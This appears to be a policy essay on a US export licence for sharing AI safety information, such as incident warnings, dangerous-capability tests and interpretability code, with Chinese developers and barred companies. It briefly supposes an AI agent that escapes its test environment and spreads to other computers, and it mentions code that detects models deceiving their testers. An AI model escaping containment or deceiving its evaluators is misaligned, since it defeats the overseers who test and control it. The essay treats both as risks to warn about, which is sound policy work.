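A similar licence would require reviewers competent to judge the results. The nuclear reviewers can call on national laboratories with decades of reactor experience, but many of the best AI researchers work for companies that might gain or lose from a decision. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could handle general questions, and the Energy Department's laboratories could advise on biology and cyberattacks. If BIS also used outside testers, the chip rule's ban on financial interests would be a good start, although it might exclude many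 of the most knowledgeable people because they work under contract to AI developers.

The number of applications should at least be manageable. BIS expected the chip rule to add about 100 applications a year. A safety licence that applied only where the EAR already require permission would probably produce fewer.

### Recipients and the problem of barred companies

In early 2025 China had no single official counterpart to the US AI Safety Institute, but RAND notes that several Chinese institutions were doing similar work. BIS could check some of these institutions and the main Chinese developers in advance and publish a list of approved recipients. It has done this for other technology through the "validated end-user" programme in the EAR, which covers approved foreign sites.

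The check would look for military contracts, military owners and past diversion, but it would miss a good deal. If Christopher Ford was right that no Chinese promise can keep useful technology from the military, a recipient's passing the check offers limited protection, especially for information that anyone can copy. Officials should therefore assume that whatever they approve will eventually reach the Chinese military, and approve it only if they could accept that. This would rule out some useful transfers, but officials would not have to predict who will see the information.

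The licence would also have to address barred organizations, the AI counterparts of CGN. Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are both on the Entity List. If either released a model with a dangerous fault, people everywhere could download it, and an American who knew how to fix the fault might need a licence to tell the developer how.

The licence would therefore also cover sending incident warnings and ordinary risk procedures to listed organizations. This permission would have to be explicit, because sending the material through an unlisted institute could still break the rules if the sender knew it was going to a listed organization. Opponents could reasonably object that exceptions weaken the sanction, but a warning gives a company little that it would want for any other purpose, and the sanction would still block everything more valuable.

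Diplomacy is another reason for the exception. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, describes export controls and Entity List designations as the main grievance, ahead of tariffs. Beijing may not take part in a safety arrangement that excludes some of China's leading developers.

American companies also employ Chinese citizens. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled the two models worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. A safety team could face a similar problem during an incident if some of its members were not allowed to read the team's own report. The licence would let screened foreign employees see the material they were working on, much as Part 810 does for foreign staff with unescorted access to American nuclear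 plants.

### Emergencies and deadlines

Part 810's limits of 48 hours for emergencies and 45 days for routine safety help are long for software, which can spread around the world in minutes.

In an AI emergency, the company would send its warning immediately and notify BIS at the same time. The warning could include what the system did, how others can recognize the same behaviour, and how to stop it. The company could send a fuller technical explanation after 48 hours unless BIS objected. The EAR provides a precedent, since its control on technology for developing hacking software does not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The two governments could also share the same warning through the US–China incident channel.

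The 45-day limit is harder to defend. The Commerce Department imposed its controls on Anthropic's models and withdrew them completely in less than half that time. The EAR ordinarily allows 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and some delays don't count towards the 90 days. A safety licence could set a limit of ten working days for decisions on low-risk information and keep the 45 days for cases that need a technical review.

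An application to share low-risk information would count as approved if BIS did not respond within ten working days. Section 57b rules out such default approval for routine reactor advice because it requires a finding of harmlessness, but the 2018 Act does not appear to require a similar finding for each export. Busy officials might refuse applications by default just before the deadline, so BIS would have to give written reasons for refusals and publish the number it issues.

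### Presumptions and firm exclusions

No public list of presumptions like the one in the 2018 nuclear policy exists for AI safety information, but BIS could write one. It might look like this:

| Information | Starting point | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Published information | No licence | None |
| Incident warning without working attack code | No licence | Notice to BIS when the company sends it; open to listed organizations |
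| Risk procedures and release rules | Approval | Decision in ten working days; open to listed organizations |
| General design of a dangerous-capability test; testing software without dangerous tasks | Approval | Decision in ten working days; end-user check |
| Test tasks, scoring keys and detailed results | Case by case | Decision in 45 days; technical review and end-user check |
| Unpublished interpretability findings | Case by case | Decision in 45 days; technical review and end-user check |
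| Unpublished interpretability code; methods of getting the best performance from a model | Denial | Applicant may show that the capability gain is small |
| Model weights, training code and details that would help someone make a weapon | Excluded | None |

If a transfer fitted two rows, the stricter one would apply. Otherwise a company could attach test tasks to a risk procedure and get the whole package through in ten days.

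The licence should exclude weights and training code because they transfer the most capability, and a Chinese developer does not need an American model to make its own model safer. The exclusion would only prevent a company from using the safety licence to send them; other rules would decide whether it needed permission to export them. The exclusion would not affect models whose weights are already public because, as Khawam points out, their developers have lost control of them.

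If the licence excluded source code, Chinese engineers could use a finished testing program but might not be able to adapt it, much as the refusal to export reactor source code leaves them with models they cannot inspect. However, test software raises less concern than training software, so BIS could allow the export of test source code that contained no dangerous tasks.

### Conditions, reports and revocation

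A Chinese recipient would promise not to use the information for military purposes or pass it on without permission. It would also report whether the information had worked, which would give the United States something in return. BIS would have little power to enforce these promises, but it could stop approving transfers to a recipient that broke them.

Public reporting is weaker for AI than for nuclear exports. The government does not publish its "is informed" letters (Just Security). The administration has also not released its framework for testing advanced models, so it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

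Congress could require a report every 90 days on each transfer to China, as it does for nuclear technology. It should also require annual public figures on safety requests, approvals, refusals, withdrawals and waiting times, which the nuclear policy seems to lack. These figures would reveal nothing about the safety information itself.

The chip rule goes too far on revocation. BIS can disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and an exporter that uses it loses case-by-case review until it finds another. This lets BIS react quickly to fraud, but in a safety licence it would make interruptions like the 2025 suspension of nuclear equipment licences more likely. BIS should be able to revoke a safety licence only for a stated reason related to the recipient or the information. Permission to send emergency warnings should continue even after a revocation, because the two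 sides would need it most when relations were bad.

### A warning about an escaped AI agent

Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets out of its test environment and starts running on other computers. Chinese developers use the same kind of test environment, so their agents might be able to do the same.

The developer would immediately warn BIS and other developers, including listed ones in China. The warning would describe the agent's behaviour, the signs of an escape and the steps that contained it. The developer would withhold details of the software flaw until the software's maintainers had fixed it.

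Even this is slightly uncertain under current law. Lawfare notes that the EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks. The exemption for incident response may cover the warning, but a developer should not have to work out whether it does during an emergency. The licence would list permitted contents, so the developer would not need to make a legal judgement about most of the warning.

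The warning adds little capability and could bring a large benefit. Much of the remaining risk is that a hostile reader would learn from it that a flaw exists and roughly where to look. Delaying the warning until the flaw is repaired would reduce this risk but leave other developers exposed in the meantime.

### A test for biological-weapons assistance

Suppose next that an American institute has a test of whether an AI model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and a Chinese laboratory asks for the test before releasing a new model.

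The institute would split the request. General advice on designing and securing the study would carry a presumption of approval. The questions, answers and results showing where models help most would go to technical review. The licence would exclude anything that would itself help someone make a weapon, even if it were useful as a test.

With only the general advice, the Chinese laboratory might still underestimate what its model can do. If the laboratory planned to publish the weights anyway, it would do better to let the American institute run the test first and return only an overall result. The laboratory would then learn whether it had a problem without seeing the dangerous questions.

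The institute would not need China's permission to test a public model. It could run the test in the United States and send its conclusion to the developer as a warning. The licence is therefore most useful for models that Chinese developers have not released, which the American institute cannot test on its own.

Forty-five days should be enough for this kind of request if the laboratory applies early. If it applies a week before release, BIS could approve the general advice first, and the laboratory would have to decide whether to delay the release until BIS decides on the rest.

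### Unpublished interpretability code

The hardest example is a Chinese institute's request for an American company's unpublished code that examines a model's internal workings for signs that the model is deceiving its testers. Better detection of deception would be valuable in any country. But developers might also use the code to find parts of a model that contribute little to its output, which would help them make the model cheaper to run.

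The application would start with a presumption of denial. The company could ask for a trial in which an independent team tried to use the code to improve a model. If the team achieved a clear gain, reviewers would reject the transfer. If it achieved none, they would still have to decide how much a few weeks of failed attempts show about what a large Chinese laboratory could do in a year.

A less risky approach might provide much of the benefit. For a Chinese model with public weights, the American company could run the program itself and report any worrying behaviour. It could also share its general findings, which the licence would treat case by case. Neither step would help the institute much with a model whose weights are private.

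The company would normally need no licence if it instead published the code for everyone. The licence cannot remove this oddity of the EAR without restricting publication, which would be much harder to justify. Reviewers could at least treat a firm plan to publish as a strong reason to approve the transfer, since a refusal would only delay the recipient's access to the code.

### China's own controls

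An American licence would cover only information leaving the United States, and Chinese law increasingly governs what China can send in return. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 November, and China does not appear to have issued final rules by early December.

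EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) gives the draft's tests for large models. One test is training with 10^26 computing operations, the figure in the abandoned American rule on model weights. Another is having at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model would also count if it placed in the global top ten in certain assessments, which the draft does not identify. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the strictest category would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents serving defence or critical infrastructure.

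These controls would probably not cover ordinary incident reports and risk procedures. But according to the Commerce Ministry's explanation, reported by Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws. If a Chinese AI agent escaped by discovering a flaw, its developer could presumably report the escape but might need a licence to explain how the agent found the flaw. Americans would face the same kind of difficulty in sharing such information with China.

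The draft would also allow some safety work. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards would get automatic licences, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as an exporter applies. Using a Chinese model through a website or an app would not count as exporting it, so American testers could still examine it that way. Moving a restricted model to a server abroad would count as an export. Chinese laboratories are reportedly asking whether this includes servers owned by foreign companies, and the answer would affect any joint test in an American facility.

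Only a temporary registration requirement is in force. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that it will last until the revised list takes effect. The requirement covers transfers of ownership abroad, licences for overseas use, and deals that give a foreign organization control. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an announcement by an account affiliated with Chinese state television that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered their open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Registration can evidently be quick, at least for well-known companies.

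The United States could make its own transfers conditional on equal treatment, but this would be unwise for warnings, because a warning that stops a Chinese AI agent from spreading is worth sending even if Beijing delays its reply. Reciprocity makes more sense for detailed test material, where each side gives up something valuable and can wait.

### Exchange between governments

The two governments could avoid company licences by exchanging safety information themselves. Part 810 similarly gives general authorization to take part in exchange programmes that the State Department approves in consultation with the Energy Department (eCFR, *Generally authorized activities*), but the rule's drafting flaw makes it uncertain whether this authorization can be used for China.

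Government exchange would suit incidents that threaten national security, and it could get warnings to barred companies, since the Chinese government could pass them on to anyone. It would also put less pressure on private speech. But in AI, companies hold most of the useful knowledge, and a warning sent from an American company to a Chinese one through two governments might arrive late and without the technical details. Government programmes also tend to stop when relations worsen, as the laboratory exchanges and the later nuclear security work did, while individual companies could still apply for Part 810 authorizations.

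### Open publication

Publication avoids nearly all of these difficulties. It needs no licence or end-user check, reaches listed companies, and has the strongest free-speech protection. It is the best way to share risk procedures, general test designs, and lessons from incidents once the underlying flaws are fixed. If American companies published more of this material, the licence would need to cover much less.

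A company that publishes safety information cannot choose who reads it or take it back, so publication is unsuitable for an unfixed flaw or the contents of a test of an AI model's biological-weapons capabilities. A licence is useful for such information, which a few competent people in China could use to prevent harm but which would be dangerous in public.

A company may also keep an interpretability program private for commercial advantage, and a licence would not make it more willing to give the program to a Chinese competitor. Westinghouse shared its AP1000 documents because China was paying for them. AI safety information has no comparable buyer, so even a well-designed licence might attract few applications unless governments paid for the work or companies expected useful information in return.
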